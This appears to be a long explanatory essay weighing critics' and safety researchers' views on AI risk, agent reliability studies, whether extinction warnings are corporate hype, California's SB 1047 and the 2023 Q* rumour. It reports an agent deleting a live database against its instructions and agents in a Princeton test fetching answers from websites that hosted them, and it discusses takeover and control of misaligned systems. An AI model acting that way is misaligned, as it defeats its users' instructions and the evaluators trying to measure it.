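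Narayanan and Kapoor differ most clearly from Bender and Hanna in how they discuss an AI takeover. Bender and Hanna dismiss the idea partly because they think language models understand nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that a capable system is catastrophic only if it also gains power, and that people can stop that from happening. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it steals them, they say, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of something important.

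They call the risk of catastrophic misalignment "speculative". In this scenario, an advanced AI does enormous harm by pursuing something its developers never intended. They mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could help settle the question. Whittaker's phrase "ghost stories" and Bender's "fantasy scenarios" imply much more certainty that the danger isn't real.

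The two pairs also want different things from AI. According to the newsletter Creative Good, Bender and Hanna don't think automation is necessarily bad, but object to systems that exploit workers and deliver shoddy products. Narayanan and Kapoor share those objections but want governments to help AI spread, by training workers and publishing more data, because they think its benefits won't arrive automatically.

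A more capable model is therefore a bigger problem for Bender and Hanna's argument than for Narayanan and Kapoor's. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, some of them turned to *AI as Normal Technology*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor called this "strange" and suggested that those readers might not have understood the thesis. Very fast adoption in high-stakes work would count against their thesis, as would a system gaining power that nobody meant to give it.

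### A hundred steps

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. Suppose a tool is right 99 times in 100 at each step of a job, its errors are independent of each other, and a single error ruins the result. The probability that it completes 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so it fails almost two times in three. Over 1,000 steps, it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. This is why an AI agent can look excellent in a short demonstration and still be hopeless at a long job.

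By the same formula, a tool that is right 999 times in 1,000 completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step has turned a tool that usually fails into one that usually works. People often use this calculation to argue that agents will disappoint, but it also implies that agents could become useful rather suddenly.

Real agents don't satisfy the assumptions well. Many can check their work, and one that catches and repairs nine errors in ten cuts its effective error rate from 1% to 0.1%. Catching and repairing errors is easier in programming, where a failed test shows that something is wrong, than in a job that involves sending money. Errors also tend to cluster, because one misunderstanding may spoil ten steps of the same job. The same number of errors then ruins fewer jobs, so more than 37% of jobs succeed. We need measurements to know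 how far real agents depart from the formula.

### Testing the reliability of agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor's group at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers. They kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24.

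Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data, and asked the agents how confident they were. They drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to assess whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with changed conditions, reports less confidence when it is more likely to be wrong, and avoids serious harm when it fails.

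The researchers measured consistency by taking the share of attempts at a task that succeeded, p, and calculating (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1. One that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and an even split would score 0. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because they wanted to measure consistency separately from success. An earlier version of the formula wrongly gave 0 to every task with both successes and failures. Readers spotted the mistake, and the corrected scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* run from 0.55 to 0.87.

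Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents coped well when a tool crashed, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Newer models were better at matching their confidence to their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were hardly any better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Newer models also broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, where incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

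The conclusion that reliability lags behind accuracy depends somewhat on how one compares them. In Princeton's ranking, the bottom agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability score of 0.69, and the top agent has 74.6% and 0.87. The two agents differ by far more points in accuracy than in reliability. But the top agent's shortfall from a perfect score is about 70% smaller than the bottom agent's in accuracy and 58% smaller in reliability, which are fairly similar reductions. The reliability score averages several measures with no common unit, so it would be a mistake to rely on it heavily. The findings about rephrased requests and misplaced confidence don't have this problem.

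In *New Paper*, a summary of an earlier draft of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that agents would be perfectly reliable in three years if reliability kept rising in a straight line. They doubted that it would, because they expected going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They thought agents would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time to do high-stakes work unsupervised, and they didn't think language models were on track for that. Developers have released newer models since the study, and it is not yet clear whether the forecast will hold.

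### The policies that follow

If AI is a product that often doesn't work, much of the law for dealing with it already exists. Raji and colleagues wrote that when AI fails to work, "suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find". The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim about a product without proving the seller meant to deceive. Warranty law lets buyers recover money for goods that don't do what such goods ordinarily do.

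Liability for injuries is harder to establish. Anyone hurt by a defective product can sue its maker, but as of 2022 no plaintiff in the United States had won a verdict in such a suit over defective software, partly because courts weren't sure software counts as a product. Raji and colleagues thought lawsuits over failures of basic function should be easier to win, since judges increasingly infer a defect when a product fails to do what it was plainly meant to do.

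Bender demanded that someone be accountable for every output because computer programs "are not the kind of thing that can take responsibility". Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious about liability. They worry that victims will struggle to prove what caused a harm, and that the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful products.

Buyers and regulators need documentation to know whether a product works. Bender wanted developers to disclose their training data and publish how well their systems perform, as model cards do. Raji and colleagues proposed internal audits like those in aerospace, where engineers list the ways a part could fail before anyone flies with it. They admitted that companies rarely publish such audits and have an obvious conflict of interest, so audits can't replace regulation.

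Rabanser and colleagues would apply product safety rules to agents according to how much freedom the agents have. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if nobody does. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they use an agent outside a trial. The rule is sensible, but a company that sets its own minimums can also lower them.

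Bender's policies also concern the people whose work a system replaces or depends on. On the podcast Technology and Security, she stressed workers' collective rights and limits on how much data companies collect. Such rights could let employees bargain over whether and how their jobs are automated, so an employer would need something like their consent. None of the remedies in her testimony to Congress would give workers that much power, though she listed the exploitation of workers among the harms.

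Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, or preparing society to absorb harm from any source. They would counter AI-assisted hacking by helping schools, hospitals and power companies find and fix their own weaknesses, and biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling dangerous materials. They oppose "nonproliferation", the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because they think it concentrates power and fails badly once a model leaks.

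They acknowledge a conflict with people who fear superintelligence. Most resilience measures would help whether or not that fear is justified, but one of them, releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously favour open release for now and want governments to be ready to change course.

Their second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought AI was dangerous enough to justify restricting what companies release. They reply that freely available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would gain little time unless governments kept tightening them. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, and that the US government is bad at this,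 which is a serious weakness in a plan that depends on governments using the time well.

### Whether unreliability is reassuring

People who worry about catastrophe can accept nearly all of this evidence and draw the opposite conclusion. *What I Researched This Week* (mindamyers, 2026) includes notes on a discussion of the Princeton study at BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. The notes describe "capable but chaotic agents" as potentially the most dangerous outcome, since it may be very difficult to predict how they will fail.

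Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which an assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database, although its instructions forbade it. A weaker program couldn't have done that, and nobody would have given it access. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a general pattern in which most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. We can therefore infer little about an agent's worst failures from good average performance.

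The calculation about 100 steps has different implications for attackers. If a tool completes an attack 37% of the time, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.63¹⁰, or about 99%. A hospital can't use a tool with that failure rate, but a criminal may be happy to, as long as the failures don't alert anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this point. They write in their second essay that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology, which is why they rely on resilience against misuse rather than on slow adoption.

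On accidents and misaligned systems, they argue that unreliability keeps AI away from power. A system has to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions, and one that behaves erratically will fail at that earlier stage. They describe this as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology.

The cases that Raji and colleagues collected are evidence against that. Michigan and Idaho used faulty systems to decide who received public benefits. The British Home Office began cancelling students' visas after a testing company's voice recognition marked 97% of English exams in the UK as suspicious. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check the results and hadn't yet consulted anyone who had it. These governments didn't wait for proof that the systems were reliable, perhaps because the errors would harm other people.

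Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that none of these failures came close to ending civilization, and that regulators should intervene where an organisation doesn't suffer the consequences of its mistakes. Both points are fair, but people would then depend on regulators to keep unreliable systems out of powerful positions, and regulators did not prevent these failures.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that even a reliable agent, one that is consistent, robust and well calibrated, can pursue goals its user didn't intend. Their own tests produced a small example. According to Princeton, agents working on GAIA often went straight to websites that hosted the answers, until the researchers blocked the sites. This was an efficient way to get the right answers, but it defeated the purpose of the test.

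*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this wouldn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, and they think defenders have the advantage because defenders can examine a system's internals and surround it with ordinary safeguards. They may be right, but that is a claim about controlling systems that work, and evidence from sepsis alerts and airline refunds offers little support for it.

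## Safety researchers' reply: the fear is older than the companies

Katja Grace, who ran a large survey of AI researchers in 2016, often hears that AI executives invented the risk of extinction to promote their products. She replied in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that she was among the people who worried about it before any of the leading AI companies existed. Others defend the warnings by noting that some executives never give them, that some employees gave up money to give them, and that calling a product lethal is an odd way to advertise it.

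Critics who call the warnings hype may mean that the warnings promote AI products, that they are intended to do so, or that the danger they describe isn't real. Evidence against one of these claims may not refute the other two.

### Before the companies

The worry is nearly as old as the computer. In 1951 Alan Turing said we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than people could design still better machines. He thought people would be safe only if the first such machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

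Grace describes how a small community had grown from a few such remarks by the 2000s. In 2008 she was trying to work out the best use of her life and wanted Eliezer Yudkowsky to explain why she should spend it on AI. The next year she stayed for a few months with people who shared his concern and argued with them a lot. About twenty of them lived in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Even in 2014 most people around Grace thought the risks were at least a decade away, and they disagreed about whether this made early work futile. To see whether such early efforts were worthwhile, she studied the physicist Leó Szilárd, who had tried to prevent the misuse of nuclear physics.

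Surveys found milder versions of the worry among researchers other than the twenty people in California, who were too few to be much of an expert consensus. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The experts put the chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three.

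Grace's own survey reached more mainstream researchers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The invitation didn't mention the survey's topic, and 352 people replied in May and June 2016. They imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes. The median probability was 5% for "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)", 10% for bad, 25% for good and 20% for extremely good. Almost half wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and only 12% wanted less. Most respondents worked in universities, and OpenAI was about six months old when they replied.

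The 5% estimate is imprecise. On average, the researchers saw an even chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years. Some were asked instead when machines could do every occupation, which is logically much the same question, and their answer was 122 years. If rewording a question can change the answer by 77 years, the difference between 5% and, say, 2% shouldn't be given much weight. But the survey does show that many researchers with no AI product to sell thought the risk was worth taking seriously.

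*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey taken after ChatGPT's release, in which most participants still gave at least a 5% chance to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance.

This history refutes the claim that AI companies invented the fear, and it shows that the people who already held it in 2009 had no commercial motive for it. It can't show whether the fear is correct or how companies use it now. One reader of Grace's post agreed that nobody had invented AI risk for promotion, but wrote "I can't immediately say no!" about whether companies were *using* it that way.

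In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) calls AGI, the idea on which the fear depends, a dream rather than a technology. He recalls watching it go from the "backwaters" of the field to an idea that props up some of the world's most valuable companies.

Critics can also use this chronology to argue that the fear helped to create the companies. Salon (2024) points out that Jaan Tallinn, who worries that the race to build AGI might soon cause human extinction, was an early investor in DeepMind, which set out to build AGI. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares say they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI existed that starting it seemed foolish, and that they advised Dario Amodei against building ever larger models. People who shared a fear evidently drew opposite conclusions from it, and some of those who decided to build the technology became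 rich.

### Executives who dismiss the danger

If warning of extinction helps sell AI, the executives with the most AI to sell should do it often. The journalist Garrison Lovely tested this in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (December 2024) by collecting technology executives' statements. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and Musk was the only current leader of one of them who had explicitly said that AI poses an existential risk.

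Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. In 2016 an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, told the New Yorker that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, apparently without the help of extinction warnings.

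Zuckerberg seems to have thought that Musk's warnings about AI were bad for business. Lovely cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which reports that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone them down. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. This is some of the better evidence against the claim that warnings help the industry, because it concerns what an executive wanted in private.

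A commentary in Fortune (2024) claims that many major technology companies had "converged" on a story of imminent doom, and that this drove up stock prices. The claim describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind better than it describes Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. Lovely's tally also has some awkward cases. Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the extinction statement. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, but a reader of Lovely's article found an interview from February 2023 in which Nadella called runaway AI "a real problem" if it happens. Google's Sundar Pichai has said the downside is humanity losing control of the technology.

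These companies also differ in what they need others to believe. Meta makes most of its money from advertising and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone, so neither needs customers to believe that superintelligence is near. A young company that loses money has to persuade investors that it may soon own something extraordinary. As OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft could even benefit from OpenAI's warnings without repeating them. Lovely's tally is therefore evidence against the claim that warnings of doom help sell AI in general, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they helped a few start-ups.

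Altman's record is harder to interpret. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That June he predicted that AI would probably destroy the world, but that people would build "great companies" first. In November 2023, when OpenAI was the most famous AI company, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" doesn't mention extinction, and the only specific downside it names is disruption to jobs.

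Lovely thinks that investors, lawyers and regulators make executives more careful as their companies grow. If so, Altman came to see the warnings as a liability once he had a large business to protect. But someone who had used warnings to attract early money and staff would also drop them once reassurance was better for business. A reader suggested that Altman had behaved just like someone who talks up extinction to win support for OpenAI and then plays it down for profit, and Lovely largely agreed. He also thought OpenAI had benefited most from such hype, though he guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015.

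The softening also didn't last. In April 2026, after someone firebombed his home, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. Amodei published an optimistic essay about AI's benefits in October 2024, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer", but by 2026 he was again estimating the chance of disaster at up to 25%. Neither man's tone matches his company's commercial needs closely enough for us to tell what drives it.

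### California's SB 1047

Legislation is a better test than interviews, because supporting a law can go against a company's interests. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which Lovely calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation led to a catastrophe.

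Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest models could miss dangerous smaller ones. Lovely blames pressure from politicians and the industry for the veto, and thinks few of the companies' arguments survive scrutiny.

Some critics had accused AI companies of using doomsday talk to obtain rules that only large firms could afford to follow. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is evidence against that motive, at least in its own case, because the bill was roughly the kind of law its warnings implied. But opposing the bill makes OpenAI look worse in another way, because a company that warned of extinction purely for publicity would have done the same. Bode argues in *Selling You The End Of The World* that AI companies don't want any regulation that meaningfully constrains them.

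OpenAI replied that such rules should come from the federal government. A person can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still dislike a particular bill. But Altman had signed a statement that ranked the risk with nuclear war, and people who believe that should be willing to accept a somewhat clumsy state law.

Some of those who had warned of catastrophe disagreed with OpenAI about the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes that weakened it, then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it, though his own AI company would have had to comply. Meta's opposition was consistent with Zuckerberg's views, since he had never claimed that the danger was serious. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to disagree. In April 2026, Fortune reported a dispute between them in Illinois over who should be liable for catastrophes caused by AI.

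### The cursed microwave

In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) imagines a door-to-door salesman from the Cursed Microwave company. The microwave cooks everything perfectly, but it also paralyses the whole family so that they can never work again, and the company estimates a 2 to 25 percent chance that its microwaves will destroy the human race. Smith would see the man out and call the FBI. The percentages match figures that Altman and Amodei have given for AI.

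Smith thinks the founders' fears are sincere. Of the two halves of their pitch, he considers the warning of extinction less insane than the claim that people will become economically useless. A company that warns of extinction can at least say that its own AI is safer than a rival's and that regulation would reduce the danger further, but it has no similar reassurance to offer about economic uselessness.

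The obvious answer is that households aren't the intended customers. The headline of an article by Jim Naureckas (2026), about Anthropic's decision to withhold its Claude Mythos model as too dangerous, suggests that a company able to destroy the world could greatly help a hedge fund. The microwave comparison is also slightly unfair. Leaking radiation wouldn't make a microwave cook better, but an AI that could break into any computer might be dangerous and valuable for the same reason, so a warning about its danger would also advertise what it can do.

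Smith's argument is stronger when it comes to the general public. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in April 2026 that AI companies "need to do a much better job" of talking about AI, according to Fortune. That August, Gizmodo covered a report that Anthropic was telling prospective investors about a public backlash. Willison (2026) reproduced a statement in which Amodei agreed that the public's negative view of AI was a big problem, but denied that warnings were the main cause. He blamed decades of distrust in companies and governments. Some people thought the warnings were losing Anthropic goodwill and had urged it to run a "glitzy marketing campaign", which he rejected.

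Bode predicted in June 2026 that the doomsday claims would get louder as AI companies prepared to go public. In October, Anthropic published the prospectus for its own share sale, in which it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

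This supports Bode's case less than it seems to. US law requires companies to tell investors about risks, and a company that leaves out a serious one could be sued if it materializes. Lawyers therefore tend to list everything, so the section is weak evidence of a sales pitch and fairly weak evidence of fear. Some of the warnings would also make very odd advertising. Anthropic wrote that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned may decline, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

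The prospectus also includes a letter from the founders, which no law required. They wrote that AI harnesses "cognition itself", and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which is both a warning and a boast. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, also observes that Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks. The founders may well believe this, but it still invites investors to see the danger as a reason to buy the shares. A company can therefore believe a claim and also profit from it. The prospectus cannot show whether anyone bought shares for that reason.

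### People who left and people who stayed

The charge that people warn about AI in order to sell it is weakest against those who gave up or risked money to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left a senior job at Google, although he was 75 and could afford to. Daniel Kokotajlo risked more when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to promise not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose a large holding of its shares. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' vested shares, but he could not have counted on that.

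Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of gambling with people's lives. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but they are weak evidence of a financial motive, since he had publicly accused OpenAI too.

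These sacrifices are good evidence that Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon meant what they said, but weaker evidence about colleagues who kept their jobs and shares, because the most worried employees are presumably the most likely to leave.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that people had resigned from AI labs with similar warnings before, but that this time important staff who were still at the company publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building. By then Anthropic had also removed a pledge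 to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The warnings raise the question of why the companies keep building AI, and Lazar and colleagues asked the executives much the same thing in 2023. In *Dear AI Companies*, published in June 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that the companies had no respectable answer, because those that believe their warnings should stop at once, and those that don't are making money from the anxiety of millions of people. He called the practice "doom trolling" and compared it to Ford announcing that its trucks might soon burst into flames and that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed.

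This is a powerful moral criticism, but it doesn't show that the executives are insincere. One of Newport's readers pointed out that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew their products posed grave risks and carried on anyway. They also hid what they knew, as a business normally would. Smith suggests two reasons why someone who believes the warnings might keep building. The main one is the familiar argument that a less scrupulous rival, such as Musk or the Chinese Communist Party, would go ahead without them. The other is that a superintelligence might make people immortal, which may tempt someone who otherwise expects to die within a few decades to take the gamble.

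By September Newport had moved closer to this view. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, written after Coxon resigned, Newport suggested, much as Gebru and Torres had, that Altman, Amodei and many of their employees were under the influence of a Silicon Valley ideology of salvation. He also argued that they could stop work on the most dangerous kinds of agents with almost no effect on projected revenue, which is nearly the opposite of the charge that they warn to make money. He now thought they might be sincere, but he was no less angry with them.

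### Whether the motive matters

Yudkowsky and Soares think most of this discussion misses the point. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In its online supplement, they answer the question *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders?* They argue that whether or not talking about the danger is profitable doesn't affect whether the danger is real. To find that out, one has to ask how very capable machines would behave.

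These safety researchers don't defend the executives. They note that in 2015 Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity, but when he addressed Congress in 2023, he left that threat out and listed concerns such as privacy and disinformation instead. But they find it strange to conclude from "the heads of these labs are liars" that AI can't be dangerous.

This reply correctly answers the claim that the danger is unreal. A tobacco company could fund an honest study for bad reasons, and people would still have to read the study to find a mistake in it. The reply does not address the other versions of the hype argument. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that warnings sell AI, and that some executives issue them for that purpose, without changing the argument of their book.

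It is less helpful to most people, who can't assess the technical arguments and have to decide whom to trust. A speaker's motives are relevant to that decision. The supplement itself appeals to trust when it lists concerned people without corporate incentives, including respected academics, the late Pope and Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. In 2023 Khan put the chance that AI will kill us all at about 15%, and called that estimate optimistic. But neither she nor the Pope was an expert on how a superintelligence would behave.

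The same standard applies to the other defences of the warnings. Coxon's lost shares and the twenty worried people in California in 2009 aren't evidence of what a superintelligence would do, and neither is Anthropic's prospectus. Newport accepts that some of the people giving the warnings may be sincere, but doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own.

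## The Q* rumour of November 2023

Coxon and Kokotajlo warned the public, whereas the warning about Q* was supposedly given in private. In November 2023 the press reported that OpenAI employees had warned the company's directors, who could dismiss its chief executive, about a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). Outsiders had never seen the project and knew almost nothing about it, but people still took strong positions on it. A good deal has come out since, so we can check the claim that the warning was hype against later evidence.

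### Two reports after Altman's return

On 16 November 2023, Altman told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in San Francisco that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward", most recently in the previous couple of weeks. The board dismissed him the next day, alleging that he "was not consistently candid" with it, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). The directors gave little further explanation. More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman had his job back by late on 21 November.

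A day later The Information and Reuters published what looked like the missing explanation. In *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023) reported for Reuters that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal, warning of a discovery "that they said could threaten humanity". Their two anonymous sources described the letter as one factor among a longer list of grievances. The reporters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do, and the letter's writers did not respond to them.

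One source described a modest capability. Given vast computing resources, Q* could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students, and this had made researchers very optimistic about its future. The sources did not specify what danger the letter described. Instead, the reporters remarked generally that computer scientists had long discussed whether superintelligent machines might decide to destroy humanity.

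Reuters also toned the story down after publishing it. An early version reported that some people at OpenAI thought Q* could be a breakthrough in the search for "superintelligence, also known as artificial general intelligence", and that Altman had hinted at the summit that AGI was in sight. Reuters later dropped the word "superintelligence" and wrote that Altman believed "major advances" were in sight. In the remarks Reuters quoted, Altman mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence.

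The Information focused on the technology, reporting that the model could solve problems it had not seen before and that a demonstration had been circulating inside OpenAI for weeks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery*, The Information credited the work to Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who had built on research by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who dismissed Altman. Pachocki and Sidor left the company after the dismissal and came back with Altman, which suggests they did not think he was mishandling a threat to humanity.

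The denials began the same night. Reuters had reported that Mira Murati, a senior executive, told employees that the letter "precipitated the board's actions". A spokesperson answered that Murati had only told staff what the media reports were about, without commenting on their accuracy. The spokesperson did not deny that there was a letter. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge, in *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023), that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no role in the dismissal. Casey Newton of Platformer also reported that the board had received no letter.

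The anonymous sources contradicted one another, and readers could not tell which of them knew more. Many news outlets ran the story anyway. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) began with the report on Q* and ended with the fear that an AGI "might come to view humanity as a threat to its existence". In the Reuters report, only the reporters' own background paragraph connected a program that did school mathematics to that outcome.

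### What researchers thought Q* was

Pocket calculators have done arithmetic for decades, but they need somebody to turn the problem into a sum. To solve a word problem about apples changing hands, a program has to work out which sums to do and in what order, and keep track of the results. Language models in 2023 did this unreliably, which helps explain why people were excited.

In *The real research behind the wild rumors*, an article in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee pieced together a likely method from published research. A model does better at maths problems when it writes out each step, because it can use its own text as scratch paper. In 2021 OpenAI had one model write 100 solutions to a problem and a second model, called a verifier, rate them and pick the best. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model 30 times larger working alone. In May 2023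 OpenAI published a version in which the verifier rated every step rather than the whole solution. To train it, the company had paid people to judge 800,000 steps.

Lee guessed that Q* added search. He had asked GPT-4 to seat fifteen wedding guests at five tables without putting together guests who disliked each other. It filled three tables sensibly and then got stuck because the remaining guests could not sit together. No single step was wrong, but the model needed to go back and try another arrangement, as DeepMind's AlphaGo program did when it explored possible continuations of a game of Go.

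The name fits this guess. In reinforcement learning, Q(s, a) is the reward a program can expect after taking action a in situation s, and Q* usually denotes that reward if the program acts as well as possible from then on. A* is a well-known search algorithm for finding the shortest path. Someone combining learning with search might well have had both in mind.

Mathematics mattered because an answer is either right or wrong. If a computer can check the answers, a model can practise on millions of problems without anyone marking its work, much as AlphaGo improved by playing itself. Researchers also hoped that a model trained this way would get better at other multi-step tasks, such as programming. Lee saw two obstacles. OpenAI had still been paying people to check solutions that spring, and he thought a general reasoner would have to learn from its failed attempts while working on a problem.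 He concluded that Q* might be an important step towards general reasoning but was certainly no threat to humanity.

### The sceptics

Gary Marcus mocked the story on Thanksgiving Day, writing that if he had a nickel for every extrapolation from schoolwork today to world domination next year, he would be as rich as Musk. His best evidence from OpenAI's own record was its 2019 announcement that a robot hand could solve a Rubik's cube. The cube turned out to contain sensors, the method did not carry over outside the laboratory, and OpenAI quietly closed its robotics division a year or two later. By then the announcement had brought the company a great deal of press and perhaps, Marcus thought, some investment or recruits. He compared this with driverless cars, where a series of apparent breakthroughs had failed to produce a car that could drive itself in any location.

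Marcus accepted that the directors might have been genuinely worried and that OpenAI might have found something that would change the world. But he didn't think a track record like this one justified believing it yet.

Yann LeCun of Meta told people to calm down. He thought Q* was probably "OpenAI attempts at planning", and pointed out that OpenAI had hired Noam Brown, who had built programs that played poker and the board game Diplomacy, to work on that. His explanation made Q* sound much less mysterious, but it also implied that the project was serious, since LeCun thought language models badly needed planning.

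Wenda Li of the University of Edinburgh told MIT Technology Review, in an article AIPressRoom reposted as *Unpacking the hype*, that researchers did not have the algorithms, or even the right architectures, to solve mathematical problems reliably with AI. Katie Collins, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, did not think that solving such problems "immediately gets us to AGI or scary situations", and stressed that the kind of problem a system could solve mattered. Collins's judgement has held up better than Li's, because language models have since gone far beyond school mathematics.

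The article also made a version of the hype charge. In a passage reposted by Fanatical Futurist (2023), it recalled that some researchers had said DeepMind was "on the verge" of AGI after an earlier model, Gato, did many different tasks fairly well. It attributed the excitement over Q* to the "same hype machine" and argued that such episodes might be "great PR" but distract people from real problems with AI. It added that the rumour could backfire on an industry that dislikes regulation, because the European Union was then deciding how strictly its AI Act should treat the most powerful models. If so, the rumour could have both attracted investors and alarmed lawmakers, though nobody had measured either effect.

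The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge blamed OpenAI's "impeccable marketing" for making the public always want the next model. It quoted the AI researcher Jim Fan, who said he had never seen so many people fantasize about an algorithm "just from a name, no paper, no stats, no product".

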